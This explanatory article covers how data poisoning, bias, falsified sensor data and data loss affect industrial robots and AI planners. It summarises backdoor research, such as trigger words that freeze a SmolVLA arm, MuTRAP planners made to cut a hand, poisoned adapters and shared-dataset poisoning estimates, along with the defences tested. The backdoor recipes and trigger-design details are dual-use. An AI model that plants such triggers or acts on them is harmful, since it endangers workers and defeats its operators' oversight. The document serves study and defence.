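# Poisoned, biased, falsified and missing data in industrial robots and factory AI

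## How data determines what a factory robot does

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that handles, joins or finishes parts on a production line. Traditionally, an engineer writes a program that specifies the positions, speeds and conditions, and the robot follows the same instructions on every cycle. If it drops a part, an engineer can read the program line by line to look for the mistake.

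Machine learning replaces some of those instructions with behaviour fitted to examples. Engineers collect recordings of a task, or photographs of good and faulty parts, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the examples. The trained model contains no written instruction for what the arm should do with a foam cover that lies upside down. This approach is attractive because robots can acquire skills that are hard to write down as rules, as Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) explain in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*. Factories also use learned models for tasks that don't involve a robot arm. The International Federation of Robotics, in its position paper on AI in robotics, lists defect detection, predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair) and quality inspection among the common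 uses of learning from labelled data.

The data then becomes part of the control system. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, states that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Accidents that corrupt the data can also change the logic. In Control Design's *AI introduces cybersecurity questions in industrial controls* (2025), Thomas Kuckhoff of the automation company Omron attributed most problems with factory data to dirty sensors, damaged cables and incorrect replacements. This is one vendor's judgement, and he gave no count.

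### The path of data through a factory cell

A cell is a workstation with one or more robots, their cameras and fixtures, and the parts they handle. A cell whose robots learn their tasks from data can involve a lot of it. Chisari and colleagues, at the carmaker BMW and the start-up Mimic Robotics, gathered 55,217 episodes (recorded demonstrations of a task), totalling 295.8 hours across 31 car-manufacturing tasks. Operators steering robots remotely produced 40,098 of the episodes. People doing the work by hand while wearing cameras produced the other 15,119, which contain video but no robot movements.

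The team used this material to train FLUX-mimic, a model that turns camera images, a written instruction and the arm's current position into the next movements. It is closely related to the vision-language-action model (VLA), which also turns images and a written instruction directly into movement. For one task, packing foam covers into slots, Chisari and colleagues varied only the amount of task data. The robot completed 45% of 40 trials after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two and 95% after eight.

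The first step is to collect training data. In the BMW procedure described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026), an operator guides the robot through the motions while cameras film the scene and the system logs the movements. A demonstration can succeed and still teach the robot the wrong thing. In an experiment reported in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), a block was placed outside the robot's camera view, and operators who knew where it was reached for it with the robot's nearer arm. The trained robot picked the correct arm in about half of 30 trials, no better than guessing. When operators first leaned the robot over to look, so that the recording showed where the block was, the trained robot picked the correct arm 100% of the time.

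Robots also learn wasted motion from their demonstrations. When the same team replaced 80 of 100 demonstrations with versions containing pauses and detours, the trained robot reproduced about 90% of the extra path length and took 29% longer. These were laboratory tasks with blocks and test tubes, and the effects may be larger or smaller on a production line. An intruder at the recording station could add such movements on purpose, and the files would look like the work of a clumsy operator.

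Recording equipment also introduces faults. The reviewers in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reject any recording in which the robot lags the operator by 300 milliseconds or more, the joint readings spike suddenly, or enough frames are dropped to put video and movement out of sync. Failure alone is not a reason to discard an episode. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a dropped cup and a frozen camera may both end a trial, but only the dropped cup provides useful information about behaviour.

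Next, people or software attach labels. For an inspection camera, the label is "good" or "defective". For a robot, it is the written instruction, often with a note of whether the attempt succeeded. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) deals with episodes in which the movement is valid but the instruction describes something else. A check for smooth motion would miss these mismatches. Attackers can also deliberately supply examples with false labels, which is called label flipping.

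The contents of the data store determine what the model learns. The NSA warns about missing metadata, the notes on how and where a recording was made, and about unintended duplicates. An episode stored twice counts twice in training. Anyone with write access can add, alter or delete episodes. Some of the training data never passes through the factory. FLUX-mimic, for example, builds on a video model that its developers trained on millions of hours of general video. Some public image collections consist of links, and the NSA describes how an attacker can buy an expired web address on the list and change what it serves. Gaining enough control to poison such a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Nobody has reported such tampering with the video behind FLUX-mimic.

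Inconsistencies between recordings start to matter during training. A joint's zero position is the angle that the software treats as zero, and it can differ between two robots of the same model. The Maniformer team added false offsets to the joint readings in 75 of 100 episodes and left 25 correct. The robot still succeeded in 66.7% of trials in the precise phase of a test-tube task, about as often as with wholly correct data. When all 100 episodes had false offsets, success fell to 26.7%. An intruder at this stage can also tamper with the training code, the third-party libraries it calls or the pretrained model that training starts from.

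Deployment puts the finished model on a working robot. Even a sound model can fail if that robot's zero positions differ from those of the robot that recorded the data. The Maniformer team tested this mismatch, and all 30 trials failed. Someone with access to the controller could cause the same mismatch by editing a calibration table, or could replace the model file.

Once the cell is running, the model depends on live readings from cameras, joint sensors and machine monitors. A smeared lens or a loose cable degrades these readings, and an intruder on the plant network can rewrite them.

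Tools wear and signals drift, so engineers retrain models with data from the running plant. This exposes the detectors that guard industrial control systems to poisoning, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). An attacker imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while the new training data is being collected. The retrained detector treats those signals as normal and raises no alarm during the real attack. The NSA offers a rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule helps little against a patient attacker, because readings that shift slightly every week look like wear.

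### Four kinds of failure

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while a backdoor is a specific behaviour planted in training that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. NIST traces the idea to the 2017 BadNets experiment, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. A trigger can also be a word, an object or a starting position. The neutral word contamination covers both carelessness and attacks, because people can seldom tell from a wrong record which of the two produced it.

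Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it works, and it can arise without an attacker. NSA's guidance distinguishes bias from random error, which may distort any single measurement but balances out on average. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove bias. Chisari and colleagues tested their robots in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and background. This was a sensible way to compare models fairly, but the success rates cannot show how well the robots would work where the light changes, such as beside a window.

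False data injection means falsifying the live measurements or commands that a running system relies on. It can happen even when the model is flawless and its training data is clean. Control Design's interviewer gave the example of a subtly altered sensor feed that leads a model to ignore a safety alarm.

Data loss covers records and readings that go missing or arrive too late to use. It is easy to overlook because software often fills the gap. When a sensor has not updated, many systems repeat its last value, so a failed sensor looks like a part that isn't moving. Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) report in *AIRoA MoMa* that they met this problem while collecting over 80,000 hours of recordings from 56 service robots. They store a marker with each value to show whether it is new or repeated.

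In an evasion attack, which people often confuse with poisoning, the attacker leaves the training data and the model alone and changes only the input to the finished model, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Stickers that make a vision system misread a road sign are a well-known example. The camera still records the sign accurately, whereas in false data injection the attacker replaces the sensor's data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the training data and later presents the trigger to the finished model. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's input.

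### Why a few false examples can teach a hidden rule

Training usually means making the average error over the examples as small as possible. For examples numbered 1 to N, the algorithm looks for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an input such as a camera image, y is the answer recorded for it, f is the model, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer. FLUX-mimic uses a version of this formula. The algorithm mixes a recorded movement with random noise, the model predicts the difference between the movement and the noise, and ℓ is the mean squared error of that prediction. When the robot operates, it starts from noise and uses the model's predictions to turn it into a movement.

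Nothing in the formula marks an example as true or false. A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose 1,000 recordings show a robot in front of the same tray. In 990 of them the recorded action is 1, "pick up the part". In the other 10, which an attacker has slipped in, it is 0, "stay still". If all the images look alike, the model has to give one answer for all of them, and the answer with the smallest average squared error is 0.99:

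$$0.99 \times (1-0.99)^2 + 0.01 \times (0-0.99)^2 = 0.0099$$

The honest majority has outvoted the false examples.

Now suppose the attacker puts a blue sticker on the tray in those 10 recordings, and no honest recording contains one. A model can then reach an average error of zero by outputting 0 when a sticker is present and 1 otherwise, while a model that ignores the sticker has an average error of at least 0.0099. Training therefore favours the hidden rule. The 990 honest recordings do not counteract this, because none of them shows what to do when a sticker is present. On trays without stickers, the robot still works correctly.

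The consistency of the false recordings matters as much as their number. If ten honest recordings also contained the sticker, the best answer for a tray with a sticker would be 0.5, halfway between the two actions. If the false recordings showed ten different wrong movements, no single rule would fit them. The calculation proves only that a better-scoring hidden rule exists. Whether training finds it depends on how visible the trigger is, how flexible the model is and how long training runs, so the number of false examples an attacker needs has to be found by experiment.

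The same average explains much dataset bias. If 10 of the 1,000 recordings come from the night shift, mistakes on that shift carry one hundredth of the weight, and a model can do badly there with little effect on its score. Short steps within a recording can also carry too little weight. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) notes that most training objectives for imitation weight every time step equally. A long reach across the bench therefore counts for more than the brief alignment that decides whether the part goes in.

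### Describing an attacker

Whether someone could poison a robot's data depends on the attacker. NIST classifies attackers by what they can access, what they know and what they want.

The taxonomy classifies attackers' access by whether they control the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs the model receives in use, or the source code, and whether they can query the model and read its answers. In a factory, different people have these kinds of access. A labelling contractor may control labels but not images. A supplier who sends in parts to be photographed controls the images but not the labels, and would have to attempt clean-label poisoning, which means manipulating the examples themselves while every label stays correct. A visitor who can only place an object in front of a camera could trigger an existing backdoor but not plant one.

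A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the system. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For example, an engineer who has installed the same product elsewhere might know the design but not this plant's data. Published attacks that assume full knowledge show how severe an attack can be, but they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

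Attacks differ in their aims. An availability attack makes the system useless, for example by adding so many false labels to an inspection model's training data that the model rejects good parts and the line stops. An integrity attack causes errors that serve the attacker, such as passing one kind of cracked part. A privacy attack extracts the model or its training data, which matters to manufacturers with trade secrets but does not change how the robot behaves.

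### Measuring success and error

The usual measure of a robot's performance on a task is its success rate, the share of trials in which it completes the whole task. FLUX-mimic fitted a control unit onto a bracket in 85% of 20 trials. A competing VLA, π0.5, scored 0% on the same robot because partial completion doesn't count; it managed the opening steps and failed only at the precise insertion. The success rate also doesn't reflect how well the robot completed the task, so the slow, roundabout movements in the Maniformer team's experiment don't necessarily lower it. It is also imprecise when there are few trials. The Maniformer team estimates a margin of roughly 15 percentage points either way for results from 30 trials.

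Detectors need other measures, because most of what they examine is normal. Take an inspection camera that checks 100 parts, 10 of them defective.

| | Camera raises an alarm | Camera passes the part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good parts | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The camera classifies 94 of the 100 parts correctly, but a camera that passed every part would classify 90 correctly. The false negative rate is the share of real defects that a camera misses. It is 20% for this camera, which misses 2 of 10 defects, and 100% for one that passes everything.

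The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines two shares: how many of the real defects the camera finds (8 of 10, the recall) and how many of its alarms are right (8 of 12, the precision). It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either share is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 8}{2 \times 8 + 4 + 2} \approx 0.73$$

The 4 in the denominator is the number of false alarms and the 2 is the number of missed defects. F1 weights the two mistakes equally, though scrapping a good part and shipping a cracked brake component to a customer have very different consequences. Where a miss can injure someone, the false negative rate is more informative.

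Crude poisoning usually lowers such scores. NIST notes that attacks on availability cause a large drop in F1 and similar measures, and that simple label flipping may need a large share of false examples to do this. A backdoor can leave these scores unchanged. Suppose an attacker has taught this camera to pass any part with a small ink mark in one corner. If none of the 100 test parts carries the mark, every number in the table stays the same.

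## Three false demonstrations that disable a robot arm

Planting a backdoor may take very little data. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) added three false episodes to 320 genuine ones and trained a robot arm on the mixture. Whenever an instruction contained a particular word, the arm moved to one fixed position and stayed there. On other instructions, it worked about as well as an arm trained only on genuine data.

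### How an episode changes a VLA

Users of a VLA usually download a base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on episodes of their own task. Bühler and Schutera used SmolVLA, an open model small enough to train on a single graphics processor. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues describe its two parts in *SmolVLA* (2025). A vision-language model, already trained on images and text, takes in the camera images, the instruction and the arm's joint angles. An action expert then turns that model's output into a chunk, a short series of movement commands that the arm carries out in order.

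Like the original training, fine-tuning reduces the average error. The error is the difference between the chunk the model predicts at a given moment of an episode and the movements the operator recorded next.

The instruction is an input, like the image. When all the honest episodes show the same task, the wording of their instructions adds little to what the cameras show. An unfamiliar word that always appears with the same arm position can act as a trigger, like the blue sticker on the tray. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) argues that any model trained on the false data is likely to learn such a link when the trigger is in an image.

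### The experiment on a real arm

The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost arm with 3D-printed parts. It had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. One camera pointed down from about 60 centimetres above the bench, and another was mounted on the wrist. An operator who knew the equipment recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. Bühler and Schutera kept 80 for testing and trained on the other 320.

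They first fine-tuned the public SmolVLA base model on the honest episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of the resulting model for another 40,000 steps. The first copy was trained on only the honest episodes, the second also on one false episode (0.3% of the data), and the third also on three (0.9%). Each false episode paired the trigger word, "!Imperio", with a fixed arm position unrelated to the task.

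Every model then went through 120 trials on the real arm. Thirty used clean instructions, and 90 used instructions with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end. A trial counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| False episodes added to 320 honest ones | Success with clean instructions (30 trials) | Success with the trigger word (90 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
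| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

To find out how the arm failed, Bühler and Schutera also compared the joint angles that each model predicted with those in the 80 test episodes. They converted the average error E into a score:

$$\text{trajectory score} = 1 - \frac{E - E_{\min}}{E_{\max} - E_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest errors anywhere in the experiment, so 1 is the best result observed and 0 the worst. With clean instructions, all three models scored about 0.94. The model trained on three false episodes fell to 0.17 when the trigger word was present, because it sent the arm to the planted position.

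The word worked anywhere in the sentence, although the false episodes had it only at the front. Success was zero with the word at the front, middle or end. The effect was strongest at the front, where the trajectory score was 0.05, compared with 0.18 in the middle and 0.27 at the end.

The claim that poisoning left normal behaviour intact is less precise, because with 30 clean trials per model, a fall of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. A 50% success rate is low for a working robot. Bühler and Schutera attribute it to the time limit, the random position of the brick, limited computing resources, and shifts in the cameras and motors. A factory would want a far more reliable model, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a model would learn the false rule more or less readily.

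### What the single false episode did

One false episode accounts for only about 21 of the 43 percentage points by which success fell when the trigger word appeared. The model trained with that episode succeeded about 50% of the time on clean instructions and 6.7% with the trigger word. The model trained on data with no false episodes also did badly when the word appeared, with 27.8% success. It had never encountered the word, and the unfamiliar instruction alone lowered its success by about 22 points.

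The counts were 25 successes in 90 trials for one model and 6 in 90 for the other. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times. The two models almost certainly responded differently to the word.

It is harder to tell whether the false episode caused the difference, because Bühler and Schutera trained only one model per dataset and training involves chance, for example in the order in which the program draws its examples. Two models trained on the same correct data could react differently to a word that wasn't in that data. The shared starting point limits this variation but doesn't remove it, and the paper's error margins describe the spread across prompts, not across training runs. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* deals with the problem by training three times for each condition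 and reporting the spread.

The arm also didn't fail in the way the false episode trained it to. Instead of going to the fixed position, it kept moving roughly as it should but didn't finish the task. Its trajectory score stayed at 0.94. Bühler and Schutera interpret this as a separate kind of failure, in which the movement is plausible but too imprecise. The score is poorly suited to testing that idea, because the frozen arm's errors set the bottom of the scale, and a gripper that misses the brick by a centimetre would hardly change it.

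A better control would add one episode that contains the trigger word and the correct movement. If success still fell, the cause would be the strange word rather than the false movement. One false episode probably made the model worse at handling the word, but only the model trained on three false episodes clearly learned the planted behaviour.

The paper presents the work as a proof that the attack is possible and lists its limits: one task, one model, one type of robot, one trigger word and one aim, all in a laboratory. The experiments also didn't test other unfamiliar words on the poisoned models. If any unfamiliar word froze the arm, a typing error could too, and the backdoor would be easier to discover by accident.

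### Other triggers and more ambitious attacks

Other teams have used different triggers, and some have tried to steer the robot instead of stopping it. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting position as the trigger. They imagine a maintenance technician who can alter the training data but knows nothing about the model. The technician later sets the joints slightly off their usual position before a task.

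*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make the arm carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate. The trigger combines a word in the instruction with an object in view, and the attacker supplies false demonstrations containing both. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with the same goal that uses far fewer false demonstrations. In this case the attacker has full knowledge of the model and runs the fine-tuning. A contractor who adapts a model for a factory would have that kind of access, but a stranger who uploads recordings would not.

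| | Trigger | Attacker's access | Share of false episodes | Result in simulation | Result on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word | Training data, instruction | 0.9% | Not tested | Task failed in 90 of 90 trials |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting position | Training data, arm position | 10% | Task failed in 43–90% of trials | Task failed in about 90–98% |
| Li and colleagues | Word and object | Training data, instruction, scene | 4% | Attacker's task completed in 58.4% | Completed in 50% |
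| Huang and colleagues | Object | Training data, model, training process, scene | 1% | Attacker's task completed in 78.2% | Completed in 57.5% |

The percentages measure different things. Guo and colleagues count every failed task as a successful attack, so their figures need the same check as the result from the single false episode. An unpoisoned arm might also fail when it starts from an odd position, but their results table leaves the entry for that case blank. Some of the simulated results suggest that the trigger made no difference. On the longest tasks, two poisoned models failed in 45.7% and 43.2% of trials with the trigger, but in more than half of trials without it.

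The real-arm tests include better evidence. A poisoned SmolVLA failed in 68% to 76% of triggered trials, depending on the task, when the false episodes contained random movements, and in 89% to 92% when the false movements followed a consistent pattern. An odd starting position can't explain that difference, so the training data must have had an effect. The result also fits the earlier point about the consistency of false recordings.

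How often the arm completes the attacker's task is a stricter measure than how often it fails its own, because a model trained only on honest demonstrations has not been taught the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues trained one model for four tasks on a six-jointed PiPER arm, with 200 honest and two false demonstrations per task. In 46 of 80 trials with a blue cup in view, the arm ignored its instruction and put the cup on a white plate. It failed its assigned task in 72 of those 80 trials. It also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the 72 failures again include many ordinary mistakes.

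Making a robot do an attacker's task is much harder than making it fail its assigned one. When Huang and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' attack with 1% false demonstrations, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of simulated trials on average. The arm nearly always went towards the trigger object but then often failed to lift it, release it or set it down properly. The robot still failed its assigned task in 70% to 94% of trials, depending on the model. It has even less to learn from the false data if the attacker only wants to send the arm to one fixed position, as Bühler and Schutera did.

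Huang and colleagues made up for having few false demonstrations by controlling the attack's design. In one simulated setting, their method had a success rate of 20.4% with an ordinary trigger object and 86.4% with an object whose appearance they had optimised against the model. With the optimised object but conventional fine-tuning, the rate was 68.8%. An attacker who can contribute demonstrations but can't study the target model would probably get results closer to those of the older attacks.

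Li and colleagues could also choose when to stop training, which a contributor could not. Their backdoor grew stronger and then weakened as training continued, and they chose training durations with this in mind. They also found that more triggers do not make a stronger attack. In simulation, a word alone triggered the attacker's task in 66.7% of trials, an object alone in 46.2%, and the two together in 58.4%.

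Attacks often work less well on real robots than in simulation. Li and colleagues tested an older attack that makes the gripper let go when a trigger object appears. With one model, it worked in 94% of simulated trials but only 20% of trials on a Franka arm, a common research robot. Their own attack did better on the Franka, completing the attacker's task in half of the trials, while the arm completed its normal task in 60% of clean trials.

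Most of this evidence comes from research arms and low-cost kits. Le Fil Robotique's *Portes dérobées dans la manipulation robotique industrielle par apprentissage* (2026) reports on a study closer to factory use, which tested backdoors on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm.

### Defences tried on poisoned models

Bühler and Schutera tested no defences. The other teams mostly borrowed methods designed for image classifiers and chatbots, with poor results.

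Guo and colleagues tried removing parts of the network that might hold the backdoor, but the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of trials. Compressing the camera images to half their quality left the attack's success rate at 86% and sharply reduced normal performance. A third method, which ties the model's visual attention to meaningful parts of the scene, lowered the attack's average success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. This is unsurprising, since the trigger isn't in the image. A controller could instead compare the starting joint angles with a trusted reference, although the technician in their scenario may set that reference.

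Li and colleagues' trigger does appear in the words and the image, but simple filters didn't stop it either. Without a defence, their attack worked in about 75% of simulated trials on OpenVLA, an open model. Adding noise to the images or scrambling parts of the text made no meaningful difference. Using a language model to screen instructions for suspicious content cut the attack's success rate to 54.7%. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction cut the rate to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks.

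Huang and colleagues found that further training on trusted data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. After 5,000 steps, the arm completed the attacker's task 73.4% of the time, down from 86.4%. Normal success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the apparent improvement was a general loss of skill. The backdoor kept between 84% and 90% of its original success rate across two lengths of retraining, image compression and blurring.

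Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had more success in *TrustVLA* with a defence made for VLAs. The defence first records how a model's internal signals behave on a small set of clean runs. If the signals leave their normal range, it covers small regions of the camera image to find one that, when covered, brings them back. It then paints over that region to match its surroundings before the model chooses the next movement. In simulation, two visual backdoors caused a 100% loss of task success without the defence, and losses of 7.0% and 2.2% with it. The defence raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack.

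The results were more modest on a real arm. The trigger reduced successes to 1 in 30 trials on each of two tasks, and the defence raised them to 15 and 24. The same poisoned model succeeded 17 and 28 times without the trigger, so the defence reversed most of the trigger's effect. An unpoisoned model succeeded 26 and 30 times. Poisoning had therefore reduced success on the harder task even without the trigger, which a careful acceptance test might have revealed.

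Fu and colleagues' method works only if it has access to the model's internal signals and the trigger occupies a small part of the image. They make no claim about triggers outside the image or about attackers who design their attacks to evade the defence. The method has not been shown to protect against the word that Bühler and Schutera used as a trigger or the starting position that Guo and colleagues used.

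Inspecting the episodes before training looks more promising against Bühler and Schutera's attack. Their false recordings contain no real attempt at the task, so the movement clearly doesn't match the instruction. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* describes a check that compares the two. Subtler false episodes would be harder to catch.

### False episodes in shared datasets

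Many robot developers train on recordings made by strangers. SmolVLA's base model comes from 481 datasets, containing about 22,900 episodes, that volunteers uploaded to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Bühler and Schutera applied the 1% share from their experiment to this collection and estimated that an attacker would need to contribute about 230 false episodes. The attacker wouldn't need a robot, because they could alter copies of existing recordings.

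The average dataset in the collection has about 48 episodes, so 230 episodes would be only about five uploads. Hugging Face now lists a newer community collection with 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors, or about 215 each. One percent of it would be about 506 episodes, the output of two or three average contributors.

The estimate assumes that the effect depends on the share of false data. Bühler and Schutera acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption at this scale. They also cite research in which about 250 false samples were enough to poison both small and large language models, which suggests that the absolute number matters more. If the same is true of robots, the number of false demonstrations needed might grow little as the collection grows. However, a false rule that was easy to learn from one Lego task might be harder to learn from a collection with many tasks, robots and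 camera positions.

Shukor and colleagues might also have removed a trigger word when they prepared their data. Some volunteers had left placeholder text in the instruction field or written only "Hold" or "Up", so the team had another AI model write short new descriptions based on sample images and the original text. This would probably have removed a meaningless word. Because the rewriting changes only the text, a trigger such as an object in the scene or an unusual starting position would remain.

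Other checks screened for poor quality, not attacks. According to its description, Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1*, which contains part of the SmolVLA training data, was selected by frame rate, number of episodes and how the videos looked. A well-made false recording could pass all three checks.

A backdoor in a base model would then have to survive each user's fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) shows that this is possible. Before anyone downloads the base model, the attacker places a backdoor in the parts that change least during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded in 79.8% of trials on real-world tasks, compared with 36.6% for an older method. But this attacker edits the model directly, which someone who only uploads episodes cannot do. Guo and colleagues also tried their starting-position trigger as a hidden mark for proving that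 a model had been trained on a dataset, and found that the mark faded as fine-tuning continued.

People who download a shared dataset for fine-tuning face a more immediate danger, because this is the stage that Bühler and Schutera poisoned, and the datasets are often small enough for a handful of episodes to matter. Hugging Face hosted 26,991 robotics datasets in 2025, up from 1,145 a year earlier, according to AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025). NVIDIA is working with Hugging Face to bring its GR00T robot model and its datasets to LeRobot, the open software library that Bühler and Schutera used to record their episodes.

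## Hidden trigger words in a robot's task planner

SmolVLA turns images and words directly into movement. In many other robots, a language model reads the instruction and writes a list of steps, and separate software carries them out. *ADM-Planner* (2026) describes such a system for mobile robots with arms. Its language model can only choose from a set of skills such as navigate, approach, grasp and deliver, while low-level controllers work out the path, avoid collisions and close the gripper. *IMR-LLM* (2026) applies a similar division of work to production lines, where a language model assigns operations to several robots and the resulting program calls ready-made skills such as moving to a position or starting a machine.

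In this design the language model does not control the motors directly, but someone who corrupts the planner can still misuse the robot through a bad list of steps, even if its motion control is sound. A controller told to grasp a knife works out how to reach the knife and hold it firmly, but it has no information about what the knife is for. If the next step names a hand instead of an apple, the controller carries it out just as accurately.

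### How MuTRAP plants its triggers

In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted trigger words in planners for household service robots. In a demonstration, they gave a UR5e arm on a wheeled base the instruction "serve apple herical", where "herical" was the trigger. The robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut an artificial hand. A video in *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows the robot carrying out a normal plan from the same compromised model when the instruction lacks the trigger.

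The attack exploits a cheap way of adapting a language model. Many robots can share one large model on a server, and each robot's developer trains only a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors that the software places in front of every instruction. The soft prompt steers the model towards one robot's tasks and leaves the model itself unchanged. MuTRAP puts the backdoor in the soft prompt, which it trains to make the sum of two average errors as small as possible:

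$$\min_{P}\;\Big[\,\overline{\ell\big(F(P,x),\,y\big)}\;+\;\overline{\ell\big(F(P,x,\tau),\,y_{\text{bad}}\big)}\,\Big]$$

F is the unchanged language model, P the soft prompt, x the instruction and τ the trigger word. The first term rewards the correct plan y when the trigger is absent, and the second rewards the attacker's plan when it is present. The bars indicate averages over the training examples.

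Al Nahian and colleagues also used optimisation to choose the trigger words. Before the poisoning, a program adjusted the probability of picking each fragment in the model's vocabulary until words made of two fragments reliably produced the harmful plan, so the triggers are odd strings such as "herical".

### How well the attack worked

The team trained seven open language models, including GPT2-Large, Llama-3.1-8B and two DeepSeek models, on 5,000 examples of household plans. Each model learned two triggers, and for each trigger the team poisoned a tenth of the data. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%, depending on the model and trigger.

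The 97.3% rate includes partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut the hand), and each step that appeared in the output counted for a third. An incomplete plan could score at most two thirds, so at least about 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps for the average to reach 97.3%.

The paper's "clean data accuracy", which was at least 99.4%, measures only how rarely the harmful steps appear when there is no trigger. To measure whether plans achieve their goals, Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The average success rate rose slightly after poisoning for all five models they tested, for example from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama-2-7B.

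Success rates on individual tasks changed much more than the average. With the same Llama model, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Changes this large in both directions may come from ordinary variation between training runs. Even so, a stable average doesn't guarantee stable performance on any particular task, which is what matters for a robot that does the same job all day.

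MuTRAP also tests whether other strange words would set off the backdoor, which Bühler and Schutera's experiment left open. The answer depended on how the attacker chose the triggers. When the team planted 10 triggers taken from earlier studies or picked at random, words that were not triggers produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to almost any word in that position. With 10 optimised triggers, the rate was 2.5%. The optimised triggers were also more reliable. The weakest of the 10 worked 97.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the weakest of the others. With 20 optimised triggers, the weakest worked 98.1% of the time.

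Different triggers can also produce different plans. In one test, one word produced the knife plan and another produced a plan to put a cat on a stove and switch the stove on. Both attacks had a success rate of 99.1%.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained and tested their planners on household tasks rather than factory tasks, and they name the lack of public planning data from industry as a limitation. *AssemPlanner* (2026) points out that a robot can lay a table in almost any order, while an assembly robot must follow engineering specifications for where parts go and the order of operations. The unpoisoned household planners completed between 37% and 69% of their simulated tasks on average, which would be far too low for a production line.

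### What an attacker must control

The attacker in MuTRAP either supplies the poisoned training data or trains the soft prompt. MuTRAP assumes the attacker has access to the model's design, weights, training data and labels during training. Optimising the triggers requires much of this access, although a data supplier could optimise them on a public copy of the same model. After deployment, the attacker only needs to get the trigger word into an instruction. The attacker can't change the robot or the large model on the server.

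A contractor who adapts a planner for a customer could meet the attack's training requirements. Getting the trigger word into an instruction might be harder in a factory, where the software could reject any instruction containing a word outside a short approved list. Such a filter would catch "herical", but other studies have used triggers that it would miss.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, used the ordinary phrase "robot car" as the trigger. Their hypothetical attacker publishes a poisoned adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a language model behaves. Each training set had about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. That is a very high share of poison, but victims wouldn't notice it because they download the finished adapter and never see the data. On a small wheeled robot and in simulation, the attack worked 83% of the time on average across four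 language models, and the models handled more than 93% of clean instructions correctly.

The backdoor changed the robot's movements when the poisoned examples contained finished commands, with numbers for speed and turning. It worked much less reliably when the examples taught the model to write "Turn left" in plain words, because the system still had to translate those words into a command. An attacker therefore needs to know the command format that the robot's control software expects.

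In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a sequence of movements rather than words in the instruction. The attacker provides the controller as an online service and adds a secret rule to its standing instructions that the robot must stop after a clockwise turn, a step right and a step left. This isn't data poisoning, because it involves no training data, but the effect resembles a backdoor. In simulations with four-legged robots and three language models, the attack worked in every trial except one, in which the robot had left the room before the attack began. The researchers inserted the three movements into the robot's recorded history, so the trials don't show how often the sequence would occur naturally.

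### Checking each step before the robot moves

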